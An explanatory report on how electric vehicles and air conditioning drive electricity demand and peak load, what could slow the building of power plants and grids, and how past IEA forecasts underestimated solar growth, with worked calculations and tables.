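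With smart charging, a driver sets the time by which the car must be ready, and software chooses when to charge it before then. The electricity supplier usually offers a lower price in return. Charging at midday can also use solar output that grid operators would otherwise curtail, but the car has to be near a charger in the daytime, which for many commuters means at work.

In *Charging infrastructure access and operation to reduce the grid impacts of deep electric vehicle adoption*, Powell, Cezar, Min and colleagues (2022) modelled drivers' charging habits together with power plants in the western United States in 2035. Peak net demand, the highest load left for other plants after subtracting wind and solar output, rose by up to 25% with the forecast number of electric cars, and by 50% in a test in which every car was electric.

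Some ways of managing the load made the problem worse. If a cheap night rate begins at the same hour for everyone, timers can switch on thousands of chargers together and create a new peak. Powell and colleagues found that moving charging from homes to the daytime reduced the need for storage, even without control software. This result depends on the region having plenty of solar power. A windy country with dark winters might do better to encourage charging at night.

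Cars could also return electricity to the grid at the evening peak, an approach called vehicle-to-grid. If one in ten of the 460 million cars supplied 5 kW, they would provide about 230 GW. The first commercial offers for private owners appeared in 2025, but planners can't yet count on that capacity because few models support vehicle-to-grid, and the IEA describes the rules as fragmented and the technical standards as unclear.

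Fast charging is harder to shift to another time, because a driver who stops on a motorway wants to leave again soon. Less than 5% of electric cars can use chargers above 250 kW, but sales of these cars are growing, and ten of them charging at 250 kW at the same time draw 2.5 MW. Trucks can need even more power. A depot that charged 20 trucks at 1 MW each would need a 20 MW connection, whereas charging them overnight at 100 kW each would take 2 MW. At 90 MWh a year, each truck needs about 250 kWh on an average day, which would take two and a half hours at 100 kW.

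## Electricity for air conditioning

Air conditioning, which Birol linked to a warming climate and rising incomes, already uses far more electricity than data centres or electric vehicles. The IEA's *Cooling a hotter world* (2026) puts the electricity used to cool buildings at about 2,900 TWh in 2025, nearly twelve times what electric vehicles used. Cooling data centres used a further 80 TWh, which the data-centre totals already include. In the STEPS, cooling in buildings adds 1,700 TWh by 2035, less than a fifth of the growth in electricity demand. But air conditioners tend to run at the same hours, so they add far more to peak demand than their yearly consumption suggests.

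### How heat and income enter a projection

For homes, the calculation is

electricity = households × units per household × hours of use × power per unit.

In a hypothetical country with 100 million households, 20% own one air conditioner each. If each unit draws 1 kW and runs for 1,000 hours a year, together they use 20 TWh a year. If ownership rises to 40%, consumption doubles to 40 TWh. If hotter summers then lengthen use by 20%, consumption rises to 48 TWh, and making the units 20% more efficient brings it back to 40 TWh. Income mainly affects ownership, though richer households also run their units for longer.

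Modellers usually measure the weather in cooling degree days. They choose a base temperature above which buildings need cooling, say 18C, and add up the degrees by which each day's average exceeds it. A day that averages 30C adds 12 cooling degree days, and one that averages 17C adds none.

According to the IEA, China and Europe had 25% more cooling degree days in 2024 than in 2020, and Japan and Korea had almost 50% more. These figures compare single years, and 2024 was exceptionally hot, so they don't establish a trend. Percentages also exaggerate the change in mild places. Measured from a base of 18C, a city with 60 warm days averaging 20C has 120 cooling degree days, and one extra degree on those days adds 60, or 50%. A tropical city with 300 days averaging 28C has 3,000, and the same warming adds 300, or 10%.

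Air conditioner ownership has more room to grow than hours of use. Around 40% of the world's people have air conditioning, while more than 80% need cooling for at least part of the year, a gap of over 3 billion people. EconoTimes reports that 85% of households in emerging and developing economies outside China face high temperatures, but fewer than 20% of them own a unit. Prices are also falling. Chinese factories make around 170 million air conditioners a year and could make about 300 million, a surplus of manufacturing capacity much like the one in solar panels.

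Heat also leads more people to buy air conditioners, so Birol's two causes are hard to separate. Manufacturers shipped 200 million units during the heatwaves of 2024. Shipments that year rose by at least 40% to Latin America and Africa, and by about 10% to Europe, India, the United States and the Middle East. Shipments weakened in several markets in 2025, when India had unseasonal rain and parts of Southeast Asia and Latin America had milder summers.

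The IEA's heatwave case assumes a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that affects weather worldwide, in 2026–27, and extreme weather on a similar scale every three years afterwards. In this case, cooling uses about 700 TWh more electricity in 2035 than in the STEPS. Over 60% of the extra comes from people buying air conditioners sooner, which they still have in ordinary summers, and the rest comes from existing units running more.

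### India, Southeast Asia and China

Shipments give a rough estimate of how many air conditioners are in the world. If manufacturers shipped an average of 160 million a year and units last about 12 years (both figures are assumptions), there are around 1.9 billion.

India will add 200 million home air conditioners over the next decade, according to The New Indian Express' *India to add 200 mn air conditioners by 2035* (2026), which reports on the new outlook. Fewer than one in five Indian households have one now, compared with around 90% in Australia, Japan and the United States. If each new unit draws 1 kW and runs for 1,000 hours a year, together they would use 200 TWh a year, about 12% of India's current electricity consumption. If half of them ran at once, they would draw 100 GW, roughly half of India's average load today.

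Southeast Asia is at a similar stage, and Indonesia's ownership rate is also below one in five. The IEA expects India and Southeast Asia's combined share of the world's air conditioners to rise from less than 10% to 20% by 2035. If the world has an estimated 1.9 billion units, the two regions have fewer than 190 million today, and India's new home units alone would more than double that number.

China is the largest market for air conditioners. Its factories export around 60 million units a year and have about 110 million left for domestic buyers, more than half of what the world buys. Air conditioner ownership in China has risen by 50% in a decade. A growing share of sales there will replace old units, which adds little to electricity demand and can reduce it if the new models are more efficient.

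Climate Control News' *ASEAN cooling set to quadruple* (2026) reports that DNV, a consultancy, expects world electricity use for cooling to grow by more than 60% over the next decade and reach 13% of demand in 2035. The IEA's figures are similar, implying growth of 59%, to 4,600 TWh, or about 12% of demand.

The IEA's projection seems to have risen. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration, the IEA's Current Policies Scenario a year ago showed electricity use for cooling growing by almost 1,500 TWh, assuming governments would not tighten efficiency standards. The 2026 Stated Policies Scenario shows more growth even though it allows for more efficient equipment, so the IEA probably now expects people to use more cooling.

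### Why 40% of useful energy is not 40% of electricity

Evans reports from the 2026 outlook that demand for cooling overtakes demand for heating this year, and that cooling accounts for 40% of the growth in the world's useful energy over the next decade. But cooling's share of the growth in electricity demand is only about 17%, or 14% if total demand grows at the faster rate of 3.6% a year. Its share over the past decade was also 14%.

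The shares differ partly because an air conditioner removes more energy from a room as heat than it uses as electricity. A typical air conditioner might remove three units of heat for each unit of electricity. The heat removed counts as useful energy, so 1,700 TWh of electricity would provide about 5,100 TWh of useful cooling. Factory motors that are 90% efficient would turn the same electricity into about 1,530 TWh of useful motion.

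Better equipment widens the gap because cooling grows faster than the electricity used for it. If the average air conditioner removes 3 units of heat per unit of electricity today and 3.5 in 2035, a 59% rise in electricity for cooling, from 2,900 to 4,600 TWh, provides 85% more cooling. The 40% is also a share of a different total, which includes useful heat and motion from gas, petrol and other fuels.

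For the same reasons, heating can still use more energy than cooling after the amount of cooling has overtaken the amount of heating. Today's air conditioners provide about 8,700 TWh of useful cooling, assuming they remove three units of heat per unit of electricity. 85% efficient gas boilers would burn about 10,200 TWh of fuel to provide that much heat, three and a half times the electricity the air conditioners use.

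### Cooling at the peak

The IEA estimates that cooling makes up around 10% of yearly electricity use but 30% of peak demand, or 1,400 GW, as much as all US power plants can produce. Those figures imply a total peak of about 4,670 GW, which is the sum of separate markets' peaks that occur at different times.

| 2025 | Average load (GW) | Load at the peak (GW) | Peak ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 330 | 1,400 | 4.2 |
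| All other uses | 2,930 | 3,270 | 1.1 |
| Total | 3,260 | 4,670 | 1.4 |

Because of cooling, grids need well over 1,000 GW of capacity that they use fully only in hot weather. Power plants could otherwise run at a fairly even rate.

In the CPS, cooling adds another 720 GW to peak demand by 2035, more than India's generating capacity, according to The New Indian Express. Data centres add about 715 TWh of consumption over the same period in the IEA's Base Case, an average load of 82 GW. Cooling adds a little over twice as much electricity use as data centres and, if data centres run steadily, nearly nine times as much peak demand.

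The 40% rise in total peak demand in the 2025 outlook is about 1,870 GW on a base of 4,670 GW. Cooling's 720 GW would be nearly two-fifths of that rise. The share is approximate because the numbers come from different editions and scenarios.

The capacity needed for cooling depends on whether planners want to meet yearly consumption or peak demand. At the earlier ratio of 0.75 GW per terawatt-hour, and allowing 8% for grid losses, supplying 1,700 TWh would take about 1,380 GW of Birol's 12,000 GW. Much of that would be solar panels, which can't meet a peak after dark. Batteries, hydropower, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants make up about 3,850 GW of the estimated mix, and meeting the additional peak from cooling would take nearly a fifth of that.

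Heatwaves can raise demand quickly. Euronews (2025) reported an IEA finding that extreme weather, especially heatwaves in China, India and the United States, caused a fifth of the growth in gas and electricity demand in 2024. If that share applies to electricity alone, the weather added about 230 TWh, more than twice the average yearly growth in cooling since 2015. By contrast, an early monsoon in India helped to hold growth in electricity demand to 1.6% in 2025. The IEA forecasts 7% growth there in 2026.

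A simple model can be used to estimate how much one more degree outdoors adds to peak electricity demand. Suppose it is 36C outside and 24C inside. Heat comes through the walls roughly in proportion to the temperature difference, which is 12 degrees, so at 37C about 8% more comes in. In a country where air conditioners draw 100 GW at the peak, that would add about 8 GW. The actual increase could be smaller, because sunlight through windows and heat from people and appliances don't depend on the outdoor temperature. It could also be larger, because air conditioners become less efficient in hotter air and people turn on units they normally leave off to save money.

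The heatwave case would strain grids more than one would expect from the extra 700 TWh of consumption alone. If growth in peak demand for cooling were also 40% higher, the peak would rise by about 1,000 GW by 2035 instead of 720 GW. The increase could be even larger, because the IEA expects particularly strong effects on peak demand.

### Solar power and the hours after sunset

Solar panels produce the most electricity on the bright days when people need cooling, and over a whole year their output appears to match cooling demand well. Citing the 2025 outlook, the Australian news site RenewEconomy (2025) reported that growth in renewables was already meeting much of the extra demand from air conditioning.

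Solar output matches cooling demand less closely hour by hour. It is highest around midday, while the outdoor temperature usually peaks a few hours later. Walls and roofs keep releasing heat into the evening, when people return home and switch on their air conditioners. Offices and shops need most of their cooling in daylight, but the 200 million new units in India are for homes, and many people will want to run them while they sleep.

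According to the IEA, the difference between the midday low and the evening peak in electricity prices reached $600 per megawatt-hour in several European markets during the heatwaves of June 2026. A 100 MW battery that could run for four hours would have earned up to about $240,000 on such an evening, before losses. A price difference that large gives investors a strong reason to build batteries, at least where the market allows such high prices.

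The batteries assumed for the 12,000 GW could meet much of the evening demand from air conditioning. Supplying 720 GW for four hours after sunset takes 2,880 GWh. If air conditioners then drew half as much power for another eight hours, they would need another 2,880 GWh. The 2,600 GW of new batteries, with three hours of storage each, would hold 7,800 GWh. Cooling would use about three-quarters of that on a night when every region was at its peak. The batteries would also have to serve other evening demand, and many of them will be outside the countries where air conditioning is growing most.

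In Australia, wholesale electricity prices in the second quarter of 2026 were about 45% lower than a year earlier, partly because batteries had reduced the need for gas plants at peak times. But April to June is autumn and early winter there, so the price drop is better evidence that batteries can meet an evening peak than that they can supply a grid through a hot night.

For now, coal generates much of the electricity for air conditioning in Asia. Presenting the agency's data for 2024, Birol said that heatwaves had raised electricity demand and so pushed up coal consumption in countries such as China and India. Extreme weather accounted for all of that year's 1.4% increase in the coal burned worldwide. In Southeast Asia and Latin America, El Niño tends to increase the need for cooling while reducing output from hydropower and wind, which can both run after dark.

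Some of the electricity demand for cooling can move to daylight hours. A well-insulated building that is cooled in the afternoon stays comfortable for part of the evening. District cooling systems, which pipe chilled water from a central plant to many buildings, can also store cold for later. Dubai and Singapore have large district cooling systems.

### What efficiency standards could save

The most efficient air conditioners on sale are up to four times as efficient as the least efficient, and more than twice as efficient as the average unit sold. More than 100 countries regulate efficiency, but the IEA finds that some require only a quarter of the efficiency that Japan and Singapore do. India has tightened its rules every two to four years since 2009, and the average unit sold there is now around 30% more efficient than the strictest standard of a decade ago, though its minimum requirement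 is still about half of Japan's.

Standards apply to new units, so the savings depend on how quickly people replace old ones. In the CPS, cooling's peak load reaches about 2,120 GW in 2035. If two-thirds of that load comes from units bought after stricter standards take effect, those units would account for 1,410 GW.

| Efficiency of those units, compared with the CPS | Power needed for the same cooling | Peak load avoided in 2035 (GW) |
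|---|---|---|
| 25% higher | 20% less | 280 |
| 50% higher | 33% less | 470 |
| Twice as high | 50% less | 710 |

If all new units were twice as efficient, the saving would offset nearly all of the 720 GW increase. Today's best models are that efficient, but it is unrealistic to expect every buyer worldwide to have one within a few years. The average efficiency of units sold improved by only around 20% in the decade to 2024.

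The first row is closer to what governments have discussed. The Global Cooling Pledge, an international commitment, calls for new air conditioners in 2030 to be 50% more efficient than those installed in 2022. If new units would have been 20% more efficient than the 2022 models anyway, meeting the pledge would make them 25% more efficient than they would otherwise be. The 280 GW saved is about 2% of 12,000 GW, but twice the nuclear capacity the world is expected to add in the decade.

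Actual savings could be smaller. Manufacturers' ratings usually describe performance over a season, and a unit may be less efficient in the hottest hour. Lower running costs also encourage people to use their air conditioners more. However, the IEA finds that India's seasonal swings in demand are smaller in the STEPS than in the CPS, despite similar levels of electrification, because people adopt efficient appliances faster.

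Using fans could save electricity without replacing air conditioners. A room at 26C with a fan feels as comfortable as one at 24C without a fan, and takes around 25% less energy to cool. If that saving applied to all of today's cooling peak, it would cut the peak by 350 GW, though many people already use fans or keep their rooms warmer than 24C. Since March 2026, when the disruption of gas supplies from the Middle East raised fears of shortages, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Sri Lanka have set minimum office temperatures of 24C to 26C.

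## What could slow construction

Factories can already make more solar panels than the 12,000 GW forecast requires, so delays are most likely to come from permits, grid connections, other equipment, and investors' doubts about whether a plant will be profitable.

A company that wants to build a 100 MW solar park secures land and applies for a permit, which may require surveys of wildlife and flood risk. It also asks the grid operator for a connection. The operator's engineers simulate the grid with the new park on it, check whether any line or transformer would overload, and estimate the cost of reinforcement. If the company accepts the terms, it signs a connection agreement, finds a buyer for the electricity and uses the contracts to apply for a bank loan. Banks rarely lend without a permit and a connection date, so most equipment orders and all building work come last.

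Durations vary a lot between countries. These are rough ranges:

| Project | Before construction | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Large solar park | 1–5 years | 1–2 years |
| Large gas plant | 2–6 years, including the wait for a turbine | 2–4 years |
| Nuclear reactor | 5 years or more | 5–7 years in China, often over 10 in Europe and the United States |
| High-voltage transmission line | 3–10 years | 2–5 years |

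A solar park can be ready years before the transmission line it needs. Developers can still propose one in 2032 and open it by 2035, but a long transmission line probably has to be in planning already to open by then. Slow permits threaten the gigawatt total most when they delay wind farms and reactors. For solar, the slow permit is often the one for the power line.

### Connection queues

More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are stalled in queues for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). That total includes batteries and large users such as data centres as well as renewable plants, so not all of it is delayed generating capacity. According to a summary by the AEA, the IEA estimates that advanced-stage renewable projects total at least 1,700 GW, about two years of construction at the 2025 pace. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) puts renewable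 projects in "late-stage development" at only almost 600 GW, probably because the agency applied a stricter test of how close a project was to construction.

Developers never build much of the capacity in grid queues. As with data centres, some applications are duplicates for a single project. Other developers withdraw after seeing the grid study, for example because the operator would charge them to upgrade a line that their project would overload. The cost can then pass to the next developer in the queue, who may withdraw too, and engineers have to redo their studies each time. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that about 14% of the capacity that applied to join US grids from 2000 to 2018 was running by the end of 2023.

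Some grid operators now give priority to the projects that are ready first over those that applied first. A developer might have to show that it controls the land or has a permit to keep its place in the queue. This removes weak projects and speeds up the strong ones, because engineers have fewer cases to study.

Grid connection queues would reduce the gigawatt total only if they get longer, because today's delays already affect the rate at which plants open. If the average wait grew by one year over the decade, everywhere and for every kind of plant, about a year's worth of plants would open after 2035. That is 1,200 GW, or a tenth of Birol's figure. The actual loss would be smaller because most rooftop panels don't have to wait for a major grid study.

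The IEA estimates that grid operators could connect 1,200–1,600 GW of advanced projects without waiting for new lines. More than half of that, 750–900 GW, would come from non-firm connection agreements, under which a plant gets access sooner but has to reduce its output when the grid is full. For example, if a line can carry 100 MW and already serves an 80 MW wind farm, a firm agreement leaves room for only 20 MW of solar panels. With a non-firm agreement, a developer could build 60 MW and cut back in the few hours when it is both very windy and very sunny. This adds three times as much solar capacity, though each panel delivers slightly less electricity.

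Better use of existing lines could free the other 450–700 GW. Operators usually limit the current on a line to what is safe on a hot, still day. With dynamic line rating, they use sensors or weather data to detect when wind is cooling the wires enough to carry more. They can also direct power away from crowded lines, hang better wires on the same towers, or raise a line's voltage. Regulators would have to change their rules to get the full benefit, since many grid companies earn a return on new lines and little or nothing for using old ones better.

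### Spending on grids and power plants

The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* puts investment in electricity supply and infrastructure at nearly $1.6 trillion in 2026. In the breakdown below, the coal plant figure comes from Industrial Info and the rest come from the IEA.

| Investment in 2026 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Renewable power | 665 |
| Gas plants | nearly 120 |
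| Nuclear | over 80 |
| Coal plants | about 70 |
| Grids | near 550 |
| Batteries | over 100 |
| Total | about 1,600 |

For most of the past decade, spending on grids lagged behind spending on generation. Yearly spending on generation rose by almost 70% between 2015 and 2025, while the IEA found that grid spending rose at less than half that pace, to $400 billion. For every dollar spent on power plants, the world spent at least 50 cents on grids in 2015 and 40 cents in 2025. Based on the figures in the table, it will spend nearly 60 cents in 2026.

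Plant construction has outpaced the grid by more than those ratios suggest. The cost of 1 GW of solar capacity fell from about $3 billion in 2015 to $0.7 billion in 2025. The IEA's launch slides for its investment report show that spending on solar rose 2.4-fold over the decade while yearly additions rose tenfold, from 55 GW to 580 GW. Grid companies' costs did not fall in this way, and their equipment has become more expensive in recent years.

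The IEA says yearly grid investment has to rise by about half, from $400 billion to roughly $600 billion, to meet the demand it forecasts for 2030. Investment is already near $550 billion, four years before that date, but part of the increase pays for higher prices. If spending rises by 20% in a year and equipment prices rise by 10% (an assumed figure), grid companies get only 9% more equipment. The IEA still considers grid investment too low.

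China's State Grid Corporation alone has approved $100 billion for 2026. In India, where transmission is especially scarce, government electricity planners intend to spend $91 billion by 2035–36, or about $9 billion a year. The European Union's grids could require $120 billion a year through 2040, according to *European Union Grid Investment Could Reach $120 Billion Annually* (Kizhakedath, 2026).

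Weak grids limit the number of plants that open, because a developer can't open one without a connection. They also make some plants less valuable, since a plant on a crowded line adds to world capacity but can't always sell its output.

### Transformers, cables and gas turbines

A power station's transformer raises the voltage so that electricity can travel far with small losses, and other transformers lower it again near users. Manufacturers design each of the largest ones for a particular site and build them from copper and a special steel that few mills produce. They also need experienced workers to wind the coils. A factory therefore can't double its output within a few months when orders jump.

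In early 2025 the IEA reported that buyers waited two to three years for cables and up to four for large transformers, almost twice as long as in 2021. Transformer prices had risen by about 75% since 2019, and cable prices had nearly doubled. In its 2026 investment report, the agency says grid costs in the United States and Europe are still rising faster than inflation, which it attributes to a lack of factories, scarce skilled labour and expensive metals. Equipment makers are expanding, but their capital spending in the first nine months of 2025 was only 12% higher than a year before.

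A shortage of transformers could keep total additions below 12,000 GW, because a missing transformer can delay almost any large plant. Large utilities now reserve several years of a factory's production at a time instead of ordering for each project. This gives manufacturers more certainty when they expand, but it may leave small utilities and poorer countries waiting longer.

Gas turbines are scarce because orders have risen suddenly. Companies ordered turbines for 130 GW of gas plants in 2025, 60% more than in 2024 and the most in 25 years. The world has never opened as much as 110 GW of gas plants in one year, so manufacturers will have to spread those deliveries over several years. By late 2025, a buyer of a large turbine could expect to wait about five years. Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, the two biggest makers, had combined order books of $169 billion in early 2026, although both also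 sell grid equipment.

The United States leads the rush to build gas plants, partly because of data centres that generate their own power. American investment in gas plants nearly tripled to $32 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects more than $50 billion in 2026. Higher turbine prices account for part of this increase. American companies and buyers in the Middle East are taking turbines that Asian countries might otherwise have bought.

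Some Asian buyers are losing interest in gas power because war in the Middle East has made imported gas expensive and unreliable. China ordered no gas turbines in the first quarter of 2026, for the first time since 1998. In Vietnam, a developer has asked to replace a planned 4.3 GW gas plant with solar, wind and batteries.

A turbine shortage would hardly change the 12,000 GW total. Coal, gas and oil plants make up 860 GW of the mix estimated earlier. If a third of them never opened, total capacity would fall by about 290 GW, or 2.4%. Yearly generation would fall by a larger share, about 1,130 TWh or 7%, because these plants run for more hours than solar panels. The grid would also lose capacity that can run after sunset.

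### Low midday prices and curtailment

In a wholesale market, plant owners offer electricity for each hour, and the most expensive offer needed usually sets the price for all. Solar panels burn no fuel, so their owners can offer power for almost nothing. When solar power can meet most of the demand, the price falls towards zero and can even go negative, which means producers pay others to take their electricity. Some accept this because they receive a subsidy for every unit they generate, and others because their plants are slow or costly to stop.

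In Spain, prices were negative in 17% of hours in the first half of 2026, up from 10% in 2025, according to the IEA. That is an average of about four hours a day. California and South Australia had negative prices in around 20% of hours.

Low power prices can reduce the gigawatt total, because investors may stop building long before the grid runs out of physical room. Suppose a solar park has to earn an average of $40 per megawatt-hour to repay its lenders. If 30% of its output would come when prices are zero or negative, and it switches off in those hours, it has to earn an average of $57 on the rest. A new solar park nearby makes this harder, because it produces during the same hours.

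Curtailment caused by a full power line is different because it can happen even when prices elsewhere are high. It mostly makes existing panels less useful, unless owners lose so much income that they stop building. As calculated earlier, curtailing a further 5% of new wind and solar output would lose about 540 TWh a year, but it would not reduce the total capacity counted.

Governments can protect developers from low prices by guaranteeing them a fixed price. Construction then continues, but more of the output arrives when nobody needs it. China reduced this protection in 2025 with pricing rules that exposed solar and wind companies to more of the market's price swings. Developers hurried to finish projects before the rules took effect, and China installed a record 484 GW of solar and wind that year. Additions in the second half were 28% lower than a year before, and solar installations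 in the first quarter of 2026 were down 31%.

The rush exaggerates the fall because it brought some projects forward. But if China kept building at 28% below its 2025 pace, it would add about 350 GW of solar and wind a year, or 3,500 GW in a decade. That is about 900 GW less than the middle of the range derived earlier from the IEA's scenarios, though that range also includes hydropower. A lasting Chinese slowdown of that size is one of the biggest threats to the 12,000 GW forecast.

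Batteries help by charging at midday and selling in the evening. Their purchases raise the lowest prices, which helps solar parks, and their sales reduce the highest ones. Where a power line is crowded, a battery beside a solar park can store the midday output until the line has room. Some markets are also improving. In Sweden and Finland, negative prices fell from around 6% of hours to 2% in the first half of 2026, as producers and users became better able to adjust.

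The IEA expects battery investment to grow by over 35% in 2026. Battery systems became nearly 14% cheaper in 2025. If costs fell by another 10%, a 35% increase in investment would pay for about 50% more capacity, raising additions from 110 GW to 165 GW. That growth rate is well above the 15% a year assumed for the 12,000 GW.

However, adding more batteries also reduces their profits, because it narrows the price difference they earn money from. In Texas, their total revenue fell by half in 2025, and companies plan to add nearly 14 GW more there in 2026. China has stopped requiring new solar and wind projects to include storage, so its batteries will depend more on market income too. If the world added only 135 GW of batteries a year, the ten-year total would be 1,350 GW instead of 2,600 GW, a larger loss than the one from the Chinese slowdown. More solar output would go to waste and evening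 shortages would be harder to avoid, although the loss would not directly remove any generation.

Even plentiful batteries can't cover every gap between electricity supply and demand. Most hold a few hours' output, and a northern country would need a huge number of them to store summer solar power for January. In 2026, China opened a large battery that stores energy in tanks of liquid and a plant that stores it in compressed air, but lithium batteries still make up over 90% of the market.

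### The cost of borrowing

Solar parks cost a lot to build and very little to run, so interest rates affect the cost of their power more than the cost of power from gas plants. For example, if a 1 GW solar park at a sunny site costs $0.7 billion, has a capacity factor of 20%, and is paid off over 25 years, the yearly payment at 5% interest is about $50 million, or $28 per megawatt-hour. At 10%, it is $77 million, or $44 per megawatt-hour.

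Doubling the interest rate raises the cost of this solar power by 55%. It raises the cost of power from a gas plant by less than a fifth, from about $74 to $88 per megawatt-hour, if the plant costs $1.5 billion per gigawatt to build, runs half the time and uses $50 of fuel per megawatt-hour. These prices are illustrative, but the difference shows why a country where borrowing is expensive might keep burning fuel even if it has abundant sunshine.

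Companies in emerging and developing economies outside China already pay at least twice as much for finance as those in China and rich countries. Lenders charge more where they fear a currency might collapse or a state utility might not pay its bills. These economies have two-thirds of the world's people but receive only 20% of investment in the power sector. The war in the Middle East has made borrowing more expensive by raising oil prices and fears of inflation.

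Expensive finance in emerging and developing economies other than China would have a limited effect on the world total, because most construction is elsewhere. In the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, emerging and developing economies add just over 600 GW of renewables a year, including about 440 GW in China. The others add roughly 160 GW a year, or 1,600 GW in a decade. If they built a quarter less, the world total would be 400 GW lower, about 3% of Birol's figure. The unbuilt plants would be in countries where many people still have little or no electricity.

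Cheap solar panels let some customers add power without needing a bank to finance a whole power station. A shop owner, for example, can buy a few to replace a diesel generator. Fifteen African countries with record solar imports in the first quarter of 2026 bought more than $400 million worth, compared with $650 million in all of 2025. The Philippines imported three times as many Chinese panels as a year before. These purchases can add capacity quickly, but they can also weaken a utility that loses its best customers and still has to maintain the grid.

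### American policy and Chinese factories

In the United States, a 2025 law phases out federal tax credits for solar and wind projects that begin construction after 4 July 2026. New restrictions on Chinese suppliers and slower federal permits could also slow construction. Investors approved more than $5 billion of offshore wind projects in 2024 and have since stopped approving new ones. The IEA expects solar and wind construction to stay strong in 2026 and 2027, as developers complete projects they started in time to qualify for the credits, but considers the later years uncertain.

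The law kept the tax credit for batteries, but tariffs on Chinese non-vehicle batteries reached 155% in 2025. American buyers have turned to Korean manufacturers, and some American factories are switching from car batteries to grid batteries.

These changes reduce the gigawatt total more than they reduce electricity supply. A gas plant with a capacity factor of 45% generates as much electricity as solar panels with 1.8 times its capacity at a sunny American site, so utilities that build gas plants instead of solar parks can meet the same yearly demand with fewer gigawatts. The 12,000 GW estimate already reflects much of the policy change, since the agency cut its American projection in the 2025 edition of its outlook.

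Reliance on China is a risk for nearly every other country. China has 95% of the world's capacity to make solar wafers, the thin slices of silicon used to make solar cells, and 80% of production capacity in the battery supply chain. It is also the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals the IEA considers strategic for energy, with an average share of about 70%. By November 2025, governments had placed export controls on more than half of those minerals.

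An interruption in Chinese exports would stop new projects, but existing panels and batteries would keep working, whereas a gas plant needs a constant supply of fuel. Subtracting wind from China's 2025 additions leaves roughly 360 GW of solar, so the rest of the world installed around 220 GW of the 580 GW total. If Chinese exports stopped for a year and importers had no stocks, up to around 220 GW of solar construction would be at risk, or about 2% of the 12,000 GW. A dispute that lasted several years would do far more damage because so few wafer factories exist outside China.

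Panel prices could also rise without a dispute. Chinese panel makers lost money in 2025, and their average production cost, excluding subsidies, was well above what they charged. If panels account for $0.1 billion of the $0.7 billion that a gigawatt of solar costs, doubling their price would raise the cost of the whole project by about 14%, much less than doubling the interest rate would.

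## How accurate past IEA forecasts have been

The IEA's central scenario of 2015 had the world's generating capacity growing by about 1,850 GW over the next ten years. Birol puts the actual growth at about 5,000 GW. Solar power accounts for most of the difference. The agency's projections were much closer for coal plants and total electricity generation, and it expected more nuclear power than the world built.

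### Projections for 2025 and the outcome

The projections below come from the New Policies Scenario, the IEA's central scenario at the time, which it renamed the Stated Policies Scenario in 2019 (Evans, 2019, *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook*). The first column is from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010* and the second is from the 2015 edition.

| In 2025 | Projected in 2010 | Projected in 2015 | Estimated outcome | Outcome compared with 2015 projection |
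|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels (GW) | 197 | 560 | 2,750 | 4.9 times |
| Wind (GW) | 703 | 844 | 1,250 | +48% |
| Coal (GW) | 2,092 | 2,161 | 2,200 | +2% |
| Nuclear (GW) | 555 | 482 | 415 | −14% |
| All plants, without batteries (GW) | 7,186 | 8,134 | 11,000 | +35% |
| Generation (TWh) | 30,016 | 30,090 | 31,100 | +3% |

The outcomes are approximate. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) puts solar capacity at 1,610 GW in 2023, and construction in 2024 and 2025 brings it to about 2,750 GW. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (Raimi, Joiner and colleagues, 2026) gives wind output as 2,500 TWh in 2024, which takes about 1,060 GW at a capacity factor of 27%. Turbines finished since then bring wind capacity to around 1,250 GW. The coal and nuclear figures are round numbers. Total capacity is the 5,884 GW that existed in 2013, plus two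 years of growth and Birol's 5,000 GW, less batteries. Generation is 2025 consumption plus 8% for grid losses.

The world had 137 GW of solar panels in 2013, more than the IEA's 2010 projection had expected for 2020. The agency's 2015 projection was little better. It showed 1,066 GW in 2040, but capacity had already reached 1,610 GW in 2023, about 50% more.

By 2020 the agency had become more optimistic. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* forecast that renewables would meet 80% of the growth in electricity demand to 2030, and that solar would set a new record every year after 2022. *Energy outlook crowns solar new king* (2020), an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, reported that renewables would generate more electricity than coal within five years. That was about right, as renewables supplied 30% of generation in 2024, against roughly 35% for coal, and the gap narrowed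 further in 2025.

But the agency still underestimated the speed of construction. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) found that the IEA's forecast of wind and solar additions in 2021 was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made a year earlier. In 2022 the agency expected solar capacity to pass coal capacity in 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. By the estimates in the table, solar passed coal in 2025.

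### Why the IEA underestimated solar

Critics have focused on the assumed rate of construction. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match actual installations, then assumed installations would stay at about that level.

The agency's tables confirm this for 2015, with solar capacity growing by an average of 37 GW a year to 2020 and then by 33–34 GW a year until 2040. The world was already installing about 50 GW a year, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed. The projection therefore had annual installations falling and not recovering by 2040. pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015) noted that projected additions of all renewables were also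 flat, at 144 GW a year, and that the agency gave no reason for the break with past growth.

The 2010 edition differed in projecting that yearly solar growth would rise, from 6 GW in the years to 2015 to 22 GW in the early 2030s. Unearthed's claim that the 2002–2010 outlooks projected only 1–5 GW of additions in 2015 therefore seems slightly too low for the 2010 edition, although 6 GW was still far below 50 GW.

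The IEA's assumptions about financing costs made the error worse. Until 2020 it assumed that developers of every technology paid 7–8% for finance, according to Resilience (2020). When it looked at what solar developers were paying, its estimate of the cost of solar power fell by 20–50%, depending on the region. In the earlier example of a sunny solar park, lowering the interest rate from 7.5% to 4% cuts the cost of electricity from about $36 per megawatt-hour to about $26.

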